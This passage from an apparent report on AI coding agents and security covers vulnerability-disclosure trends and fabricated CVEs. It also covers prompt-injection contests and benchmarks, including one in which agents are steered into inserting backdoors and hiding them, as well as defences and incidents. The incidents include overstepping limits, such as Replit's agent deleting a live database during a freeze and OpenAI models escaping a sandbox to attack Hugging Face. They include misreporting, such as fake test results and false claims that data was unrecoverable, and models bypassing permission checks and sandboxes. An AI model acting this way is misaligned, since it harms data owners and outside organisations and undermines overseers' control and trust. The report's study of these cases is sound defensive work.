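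The estimate could still be too low because it corrects for missing markers but not for advisories without a traceable fix. If AI code caused the same share of the flaws in those advisories, the count would rise from 78 to 325 before any correction for missing markers. But many products without a public fix are closed-source, and their developers may use AI differently. A better estimate would need a sample of projects whose developers know which code their agents wrote.

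### How large the surge is

GitHub's staff check advisories about open-source packages before adding them to the reviewed part of its database. *Agents on the Patch Path* counts 10,492 reviewed advisories dated 2026 as of 23 September, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each year from 2023 to 2025. OpenClaw accounted for 629 of these, the largest share, but without them the 2026 total would still be 2.7 times that of the highest earlier year.

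Monthly disclosures across the wider CVE system also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's article *Google* (2026) for the news site The Record. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 67,000 new CVE records in 2026 by late September, and experts expect about 96,000 by the end of the year.

Part of this growth predates coding agents. Annual submissions to the National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that the company published 509 CVE records in 2020 and 2,903 in 2025. GitHub expected to publish over 50% more in 2026 if the trend continued. The tripling of reviewed advisories within nine months is well beyond that trend, although reviewed advisories and GitHub's own CVE records are different counts.

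The number of new records depends on how many flaws exist, how many of them people find, and how many of those they record:

new records = undiscovered flaws × share found × share of those recorded + false records

More code and worse code both add undiscovered flaws. Suppose public software contains 100,000 such flaws, and people find 5% of them in a year and record 80% of those they find, which gives 4,000 records. If agents add another 10,000 flaws, the number of records rises to 4,400. If no one writes new code but AI tools raise the share of flaws found to 15%, it rises to 12,000.

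The invented numbers illustrate why a sudden surge in reported flaws is more likely to come from more searching than from new flaws. Software has accumulated flaws for decades, and one year's code adds comparatively few. The example would be misleading if people found flaws in new code much faster than in old code. OpenClaw, a new project, suggests this can happen, because its advisories rose from a little over 300 in March to more than 600 in September.

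### More code and worse code

Some of the surge comes from new software. Google's security researchers tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related products between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them from 2026. About half of the 2026 flaws affect frameworks that coordinate AI agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. Another 212 affect software that runs AI models, and nearly a quarter of those involve server-side request forgery or interfaces that require no login.

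AI software widens the attack surface whether people or agents wrote it. But the 1,500 flaws found in it are only about 2% of the CVE records published in 2026, so it accounts for little of the growth in records.

The evidence for worse code is even weaker. Even the 700 cases at the top of Zhao's range would be only 1.5% of the advisories his team had scanned, or about 6% of those with a traceable fix. That would be many vulnerabilities, but far too few to triple the total. This argument applies only up to March. Flaws that agents wrote in 2025 and early 2026 may have surfaced since then, and there are no published figures from the radar to check this against.

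### Flaws that AI finds

The most detailed analysis of vulnerability discovery is *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). GTIG examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026 and concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and the kinds of flaws people find. Google has a commercial interest in security warnings here too.

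*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws GTIG considered likely AI discoveries allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine over a network. The share among other flaws was 26%. GTIG also graded the flaws on its own risk scale, which differs from CVSS.

| GTIG's grade | Likely found by AI | Found by other means |
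|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

The two groups therefore differ in their shares of low-risk and medium-risk vulnerabilities. The share above medium risk is about the same in both, even though the vulnerabilities found by AI allow remote code execution nearly twice as often.

GTIG thinks the contrast arises largely because researchers direct their agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries between levels of privilege, where flaws tend to be serious. An agent that searched random software might find much the same mixture of flaws as everyone else. The figures also provide no evidence about AI-written code, because an AI tool can find a flaw that a person wrote twenty years ago.

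CVE records have no standard field for AI discovery, so nobody can calculate how much of the surge it explains. GTIG can identify only the cases in which someone credits an AI tool. Cloud companies often don't request a CVE number when they fix flaws that AI found in their own services, so AI has found more flaws than the records show.

AI tools have found bugs even in SQLite, a mature database program with an exceptionally thorough test suite. After version 3.53.0 came out in April 2026, the software blogger Voss writes, there was a rush of AI-aided bug reports. Three further releases dealt with them, and the last consisted mostly of fixes for bugs that AI had found. By August the reports were fewer and concerned increasingly minor problems. In one case an agent noticed a mistake that the automated tests had missed, although they had run every branch of the function many thousands of times.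 The developers fixed it the same day, before any release contained it.

This fits deSouza's prediction that reports about well-maintained software would rise and then fall. However, SQLite is only one project, and it is unusually well maintained. Many of the bugs also had no bearing on security, so the episode is better evidence of AI's ability to search mature software effectively than of its effect on CVE numbers.

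### More reporting and a longer queue

Flaws enter GitHub's reviewed database mainly by two routes. A project's maintainers can publish an advisory on GitHub, or GitHub can take the flaw from the National Vulnerability Database. *Agents on the Patch Path* gives the number of advisories from each route, and these totals can be used to calculate approximate monthly averages.

| Where the advisory came from | July 2022 to August 2025 | January to 23 September 2026 | Growth |
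|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own GitHub advisory | 121 a month | 950 a month | 7.8 times |
| The National Vulnerability Database | 152 a month | 234 a month | 1.5 times |

Most of the surge on GitHub thus came through advisories that maintainers publish themselves. Some of these flaws would previously have arrived through the other route, which explains part of the eightfold growth, but the total across both routes still rose more than fourfold. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* reports simultaneous increases in private vulnerability reports, advisories from projects and requests for CVE numbers.

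More private reports could mean that people are finding more flaws or that they are reporting flaws they used to ignore, and the database figures can't be used to separate the two. AI tools probably contribute to both, because they can both find flaws and write the reports.

GitHub's staff have not kept up with the advisories awaiting review. They published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, more than five times the usual monthly number, and the queue still grew. For advisories that began on a project's own page, the median wait for review rose from 0.4 days for those added to the reviewed database in January to 41.4 days for those added in September. The annual total of 10,492 therefore understates how many flaws maintainers had disclosed by then.

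The delay matters because GitHub uses reviewed advisories to warn projects automatically about vulnerable libraries. A flaw may now be public for six weeks before the warning goes out, while attackers can read the library's own advisory on the first day.

### Invented vulnerabilities

Some of the new records describe flaws that don't exist. In July 2026, a new GitHub account published more than 50 advisories, many of them about SQLite. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, tested six of the SQLite reports for the security company JFrog. Three had critical severity scores and three had high ones. Red Hat, which maintains a version of Linux for companies, initially gave one of the six the maximum score of 10.

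Berger compared each report with SQLite's source code, then compiled the official releases and ran the supposed attacks with a tool that detects memory errors. None worked. One report described a flaw in a function that was added only after the version in question was released. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines. A third cited a fix in a release where the relevant file had not changed.

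JFrog's wider audit covered 55 advisories from the account. It judged 54 completely fabricated and found a real bug in the other. Berger believes a language model wrote the advisories, partly because an AI text detector flagged them. Such detectors are unreliable, but made-up functions and line numbers like these are a familiar kind of language model mistake.

The reports were accepted because no stage of the process requires anyone to reproduce the flaw. MITRE accepts submissions through a public form without checking who sent them, and the submitter can propose a severity score. The National Vulnerability Database used to examine new records in detail, but it largely stopped in February 2024 when it could no longer handle the volume. Coopersmith (2026) noted on a security mailing list, in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, that MITRE appears to have rejected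 the whole batch on the day JFrog published its findings.

Fifty-four false records are less than 0.1% of the CVEs published in 2026, so known fabrications account for almost none of the surge. Others may remain undiscovered, especially for projects that lack SQLite's expert maintainers and its official list of real vulnerabilities. GitHub's reviewed advisories should contain fewer false records than the CVE total, since staff validate each advisory. Even a small number of false records can do harm. Companies that repair critical flaws first would have started with these, and Berger warns that an AI agent assigned to fix one might change working code to remove a flaw that doesn't exist.

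### How often attackers use the flaws

Most real vulnerabilities have no known attacks against them either. GTIG saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. At that rate, attackers would have exploited fewer than one of the 78 flaws in the radar's data, though Zhao said such flaws "lead to breaches".

Exploitation is nevertheless rising. GTIG recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. A longer queue of reports or a batch of fake ones can't inflate these counts. Flaws that attackers used before the vendor knew of them rose from 8 to 11 a month. The rest of the increase came from flaws that were already public, and GTIG suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working attacks. Better detection of attacks could also explain some of the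 increase.

Finding flaws with AI can add to this problem even when defenders do it. An AI agent built by Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw that let anyone run commands on certain BeyondTrust remote-access products without logging in. GTIG saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days. They stole data and installed software that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Finding the flaw was still useful, because someone else might have found it and kept it secret, but only customers who installed the fix quickly benefited.

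### Repairs that involve agents

Agents also help fix recorded flaws. For *Agents on the Patch Path*, researchers from several Brazilian universities, the University of Notre Dame and Siemens searched the histories of 7,643 projects for commits with signs of coding agents, then checked whether reviewed advisories cited any of those commits.

The search initially matched 498 advisories. The researchers removed 29 because the "Devin" credited in those commits was a person, not the AI agent. Of the 469 left, 448 cite a commit that credits an AI tool. The other 21 cite a commit that added an agent's configuration file, which is weaker evidence. Claude appears in 68% of those 448, again partly because it credits itself in commits.

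Agents' visible share of this work has grown quickly. Until November 2025, at most 1.1% of each month's advisories cited such a commit. From July to September 2026, the monthly share was 6.4% to 9.9%. The real share is probably higher, because markers often disappear when a project merges the work and many advisories don't cite a commit at all.

People seem to use agents to fix serious vulnerabilities as well as minor ones. Of the 469 advisories, 53.1% were rated high or critical severity, compared with 50.3% of the other advisories from the same months. But the study doesn't show whether the fixes worked or how much of each one an agent wrote, and some of the cited commits may contain a test or a copy of the fix for an older version.

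The researchers measured speed only for GitHub's review of advisories after they became public. Among advisories from projects' own pages, those with agent involvement waited a median of 7.4 days for review, compared with 5.3 days for others from the same weeks. This small difference doesn't show whether agents help maintainers write fixes faster, because that work usually happens before publication.

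The types of flaws give more reason to suspect that agents are repairing flaws that agents introduced. Server-side request forgery made up 11.1% of the advisories with agent involvement, compared with 5.4% of the others, and missing authentication made up 4.1%, compared with 1.8%. Agents did very badly on server-side request forgery in LSCBench, and auditors found many missing login checks in vibe-coded applications. But cross-site scripting doesn't fit this explanation. Models often fail to prevent it in Veracode's tests, yet it was only half as common among the advisories with agent involvement as among the others. The researchers suggest that projects that adopted agents early may simply be more prone to certain flaws.

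Comparing the 469 repairs with the radar's 78 flaws can't show that agents fix more flaws than they introduce. The repairs are recent, so an agent could have taken part in any of them, but the flaws they fixed may date from years before agents existed. Running the radar's method on the same 469 advisories would help to settle the question, because it would identify who wrote each flaw as well as who fixed it.

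## Tests of attacks on agents that run code

A coding agent reads text from strangers and runs commands with its user's access, so an attacker who can steer the agent may not need a flaw in the code it writes. The best current models resist nearly all known attacks in standard tests. But an automated attacker that could practise on the test tasks beforehand succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of 40 coding tasks, even with a protective filter on.

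### From hostile text to harmful action

Suppose the charity asks its agent to fix a bug that a stranger has reported. The harness fetches the report and adds it to the text the model is working from. If the stranger has hidden an instruction in the report, the model may treat it as part of the job and respond with a tool call, for example to run a command or change a file. The harness checks the call against its permission rules and, if they allow it, carries it out with the charity's access, so the stranger doesn't have to log in to anything.

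In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instruction reaches the agent through a tool, whereas in a direct one, the user types an instruction to override the developer's rules. Coding agents are mainly at risk from the indirect kind, since their users rarely want to attack their own systems.

One hostile text can reach many agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with a hidden instruction, which an attacker can send to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. A comment in a popular code library could work the same way. If 1,000 agents read it and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect one success.

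The harm depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose an agent reads 500 hostile texts in a year and follows the instructions in 1% of them, so attackers take control five times. If it can edit only a copy of the charity's code, the result is five bad changes that a reviewer might catch. If it also has the database password and can connect to the internet, the result could be five thefts of the volunteers' addresses, which nobody can undo. Extra permissions can also increase the number of attacks, because an agent that can browse the web reads more text from strangers.

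### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Early benchmarks such as AgentDojo (2024) tested agents that use tools, but not coding agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest that covered both. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

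Of the contest's 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents. For these, the organisers copied real open-source projects and let participants place text where an outsider plausibly could, such as in a comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. In one kind of attack, participants had to get an agent to insert a backdoor instead of fixing a bug. In nearly all scenarios, they also had to get the agent to conceal what had happened when it wrote its final message, because users often read only that message.

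Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so an attacker who knows how to fool one agent may find it easier to fool others.

Participants saw how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The 3.2% figure is closer to the chance that a single attack works, though it leaves out any successes that participants didn't submit.

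Attackers in the contest had more information than they normally would, because they could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within one turn. But the rule about concealment lowers the measured vulnerability, because an attack that made an agent send off a password would usually have counted as a failure if the agent then mentioned it to the user.

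Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran the contest. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour or target a particular company. Attackers could still choose where to spend their time, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.

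### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. At the contest's lowest rate, 0.5%, the chance in 100 attempts would be 39%.

In published tests, the chance that at least one attack on a scenario succeeds grows more slowly than the independence formula predicts. The table compares the formula's predictions with the measured results. The Claude Opus 4.6 result comes from VentureBeat, and the others come from Anthropic.

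| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, known attacks | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, known attacks | 0.6% | 15 | 9% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, with filter | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with filter | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a desktop | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

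The gap arises because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In the coding test of Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded at least once in 18 tasks and never in the other 22. Its average success rate in those 18 tasks was about 4.6%, so repeated attempts mostly added successes on tasks where the agent was already weak. The average understates the risk to owners of the weakest setups, and attackers can often choose those targets.

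### The newest figures on known attacks

In OpenAI's own tests, its newest models almost never obey direct prompt injections but obey indirect ones much more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in August 2026. The smaller Terra and Luna models failed against 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports October results for GPT-6 Sol equivalent to failure rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones.

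If OpenAI used the same indirect tests both times, the newer Sol model failed about a quarter less often. If attempts were independent, a 2.87% success rate per attempt would still give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The true figure is probably lower, for the reason above. These percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure the chance that a company using the model will suffer a breach.

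Anthropic reports results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks from a contest. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that worked on many models and replayed them in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it caused irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Within 15 attempts, an attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall, 0.3% in the coding scenarios and 4.1% in the scenarios where the agent controlled a desktop.

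The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison leaves out models attacked in the contests, since the attacks would have been tailored to them. It may still be uneven, because Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models with certain misuse filters on and the other companies' models with whatever protections their public services had.

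A low score shows resistance to attacks already collected, and it can change when the collection does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's original result on this benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%. For that card, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, using data freed up when it stopped reporting results for some older models that people had attacked in recent contests. The September test also let the misuse filters pass some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the entire rise.

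### Attackers that practise on the test

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, is a harder test because it learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios, out of 40, in which at least one attempt succeeded. The filter inspects text from tools before the model acts on it. All the models could reason at length before acting.

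| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with filter | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

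In two tests on the same 40 scenarios, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% because the attacker had improved. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempted attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed, but that may also have been partly because of the limits of the attacks.

Anthropic considers the stronger test far more permissive than real conditions, because real attackers can't rehearse on the exact task and they risk detection each time they fail. This is a fair reason not to use the 90% figure as a forecast. But many developers use the same harness and public libraries, so an attacker can rehearse on something close to the real target.

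Most of Fable 5.1's failures came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has a filter meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, which passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, the filter passed on about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among these, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The misuse filter thus reduced one danger but increased another. Users of Fable 5.1 get the same fallback, so 56.87% is the right figure for the product without the extra filter. We can't infer from the zero how Fable 5.1 would do if it answered every request, because the misuse filter may have sent the most aggressive attacks to Opus 4.8.

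The evidence of progress is better for agents that control a desktop through screenshots and mouse clicks. With 200 attempts, attackers got through Opus 4.6's defences in 78.6% of scenarios in February 2026, or 57.1% with safeguards on. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of desktop scenarios Anthropic used in September. In that test, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of the 14 scenarios, with 2 successes in 2,800 attempts. If the attackers were comparable, that is a large improvement in seven months. A stronger attacker could undo some of it, as happened in the coding test.

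### Flaws in the software around the model

An agent can be unsafe even if its model ignores every injection, because the harness and connected tools can also have vulnerabilities. A connector that uses the Model Context Protocol may return text that contains an injection. The connector's own code may also have an ordinary flaw, such as running part of its input as a command, that an attacker can exploit regardless of what the model does.

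The two kinds of weakness can also combine. Cross cites EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker use indirect injection to extract data without the victim clicking on anything. The flaw got a CVE record because it affected a specific product that Microsoft could repair. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in hostile text has no such record and no single fix, so counts of published vulnerabilities capture only part of the problem.

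Sandboxes, the isolated environments that limit which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach, can also be faulty. While an outside partner was testing Fable 5.1, the model used a vulnerability in its sandbox to read files outside it. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, and no attacker was involved. But if a model can find such a vulnerability while doing its work, an attacker who controls the model might be able to use it too.

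Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model and found it working around broken permission checks and, in very rare cases, starting helper agents with those checks disabled. The model did this to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

### Packages that don't exist

An attacker can also compromise an agent without giving it hostile instructions, by registering a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent. If the agent installs the package, the package may run the attacker's code with the agent's permissions.

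Spracklen and colleagues found that 19.7% of the packages that models recommended did not exist. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the figure is a poor estimate for today's agents. The rate is also per package, so if each program needed three packages and the errors were independent, 48% of programs would have included at least one invented name.

Today's agents can look up a package's name before installing it, which should catch names that nobody has registered. The lookup doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. The agent would then have to check something else, such as the package's age, its author or how many other projects use it. A company can instead restrict agents to a list of approved packages. This blocks new malicious packages but also delays the use of any new library until somebody has checked it.

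### What the defences achieve and what they cost

Developers can intervene at several points between the hostile text and the harm. The table shows the measured effects and main drawback of each defence.

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Cut successful coding attacks on Opus 5 from 91% to 18% of attempts, and on Sonnet 5 from 19% to 16% | Can stop work on harmless text that resembles an attack |
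| Auto mode, which adds a check on the agent's actions | Cut the browser scenarios in which attacks beat Fable 5.1 from 10 to 0 out of 110 | Can block legitimate actions |
| Approval prompts | Paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | Interrupts the user, who approves 97% of requests anyway |
| Sandbox | Contains the harm from a hijacked agent, but Fable 5.1 got out of one | Cuts the agent off from outside packages, documentation and live systems |
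| Narrow permissions | No comparable test, but an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have | Somebody else must do the steps that the agent can't |

The filter's effect varied widely between models. Against the stronger attacker, it cut successful attempts by 80% on Opus 5, 61% on Fable 5 and only 19% on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 resisted more attacks without the filter, so the ones that succeeded may have been the kind that the filter also misses. Even on Opus 5, the attacker eventually succeeded in all 40 scenarios. The filter mainly forced the attacker to make more attempts, which is useful if somebody is watching for failed ones.

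Letting a model reason for longer was not a reliable defence either. In the desktop scenarios, extended reasoning lowered Opus 5's failure rate from 3.57% to 0.18% of attempts. In the coding scenarios with the stronger attacker, the rate was slightly higher with reasoning (90.93%) than without it (84.94%). Gray Swan also found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used extended reasoning, so older comparisons between runs with and without it are unreliable.

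Auto mode, which combines the filter with an automatic check on each potentially dangerous action, had the best result. In the browser test, attackers made 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 29 without the safeguards. Even with no successes in 1,100 independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would give attackers a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

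Those attacks were also developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and weren't designed to beat auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code that, by his account, gets past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code. Although one method's success rate can't show how often auto mode fails in general, an attacker needs only one method that works.

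Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers of auto mode independently. But the second layer helps less if both miss the same attacks, and Rehberger's result suggests that some attacks get past both.

The rarer attacks are, the more false alarms a filter raises for each attack it catches. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a week, and five of them involve hostile text. A filter that wrongly stops 1% of harmless calls will interrupt the agent about 100 times a week and catch at most five attacks. Users who find this annoying may switch the filter off. The coding tests counted only attacks, so they don't measure how often Anthropic's filter interrupts harmless work.

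When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection far from a solved problem, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. This strengthens the case for limiting what a hijacked agent can do, because that protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack. The obvious first step is to remove one of the three abilities that Willison warned about, since removing any of them prevents the theft of data.

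For the charity, this might mean giving the agent that reads strangers' bug reports a copy of the code to work on, but no database password and no way to publish. A volunteer would then have to move each finished change to the live site, which takes time and makes the agent less convenient. An attacker could still get the agent to write a backdoor into a change, and the volunteer might merge it without noticing.

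## Incidents involving agents with real access

Incident reports describe failures and attacks involving agents with access to important systems. In the summer of 2025, an agent deleted a company's live data, an outsider tampered with a popular coding assistant, and malware used agents that its victims had already installed. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations during security tests.

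### Replit: an agent deletes live data

Replit is a platform where people build applications by instructing an agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building a web application there, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit hosted both the application and its database, and the agent could access the live data while it worked on the code.

In July 2025 Lemkin, whose company is SaaStr, declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted the live database anyway. It also produced fake data and false test results, according to the incident summary on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page.

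The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit has since begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and has added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the records, but he recovered them. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost them for good.

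Most of the details come from Lemkin, who posted screenshots during the incident. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and called this unacceptable (SFist, 2025). The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but an agent's explanation of its own actions is poor evidence of the cause.

### Amazon Q: an altered coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that developers can add to the editor Visual Studio Code. It had more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The assistant ran on developers' own machines, which often hold credentials for their cloud accounts.

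On 17 July 2025, Amazon released a version of Amazon Q containing an outsider's instruction to delete local files and cloud resources, including stored data, servers and user accounts. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) calls this a prompt injection, but the instruction came with the product, so users didn't have to open any hostile text.

The outsider had used an access token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process included it automatically, according to a security bulletin by AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division. Nobody caught the change before it reached users.

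Amazon found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, and reported no damage to customers. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* says the attacker reportedly meant the instruction as a warning about weak security. Because the code never ran, the incident doesn't show whether the assistant would have followed the instruction.

Amazon established most of the facts by inspecting its own code. The attacker gave the news site 404 Media an account that differs in tone, claiming to have received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". AWSInsider dates Amazon's bulletin to 19 July, but TechRepublic says the first public acknowledgement came on 23 July, almost a week after the release.

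### Nx: malware that used its victims' agents

Nx, a tool for building software, had 4.6 million weekly downloads when it was compromised in a supply chain attack, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). Many of its users had also installed a coding agent with access to their files, such as Claude Code, Gemini or Amazon Q.

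In August 2025, attackers stole the token that Nx's developers used to publish new versions of the software, then released malicious versions. The malware searched each victim's computer for coding agents and instructed any it found to look for sensitive files. It then posted the stolen material publicly under the victim's GitHub account, according to the security company Snyk.

The stolen token was enough to publish a new version, and the malware ran as soon as somebody installed the package, with no further check at either step. An agent's owner had no chance to approve the search because the malware instructed the agent directly.

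The malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025). Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the attackers stole thousands of developer credentials. The malware also collected passwords and keys by ordinary means, so it's unclear how many credentials the attackers would have missed without the agents.

Several security companies analysed the packages separately. All of them sell protection against such attacks, but others could examine the same code, so their findings are easier to check than most company accounts. Snyk also estimates that Claude Code wrote a contribution to Nx on 21 August that played a part in the attack. If Snyk is right, the attack involved both AI-written code and hijacked agents.

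### Attackers in 2026

Attackers can also run their own agents. In a case Google's investigators described in September 2026, an intruder broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built an automated attack tool there from an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. Because the intruder decided what the agents could do, the approval prompts that protect ordinary users did not restrict the agents. They handled most technical problems without an operator and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

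In May 2026 attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used software library, and used it to reach two OpenAI employees' devices. NTD's *OpenAI Says No User Data Breached After Security Issue With Open-Source Library* reports that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from code repositories, but that OpenAI found no evidence they had reached user data or production systems. Unlike the Nx case, this attack has no known connection to an agent's behaviour. It is relevant here because attackers who alter an AI company's software could reach everyone who uses it.

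### OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face

The largest known case began during an OpenAI security test in July 2026. OpenAI had given several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, hacking exercises in an isolated environment. The models exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the solutions to the exercises.

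The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days. It also reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI hadn't authorised.

The isolation failed, and OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the message board before the break-in. Ross McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, therefore treats the case mainly as a failure of containment. Such a failure explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked a real company.

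The agents reached Hugging Face's live systems and customers' environments on other services. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) notes that the incident affected more organisations than OpenAI first reported.

Outsiders investigated this case more thoroughly than any of the others. Hugging Face published a 23-page report (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI later released its own findings alongside reviews by METR and another research organisation. The early accounts were badly wrong about the scale, with an estimate of one or two agents before METR's review. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left some questions unanswered even after these reports.

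### Four cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026 and added a fourth case in a September assessment.

In all four, a model had permission to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but didn't say which systems it could attack. In fact, the machines were connected to the internet, and the models entered real systems:

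- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually acknowledged that the company's system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, while repeatedly reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
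- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it had been unable to abort its task.

Nobody had properly checked that the machines were offline. Live monitoring might also have revealed the problem, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had run them without the safeguards that block hacking in its public products.

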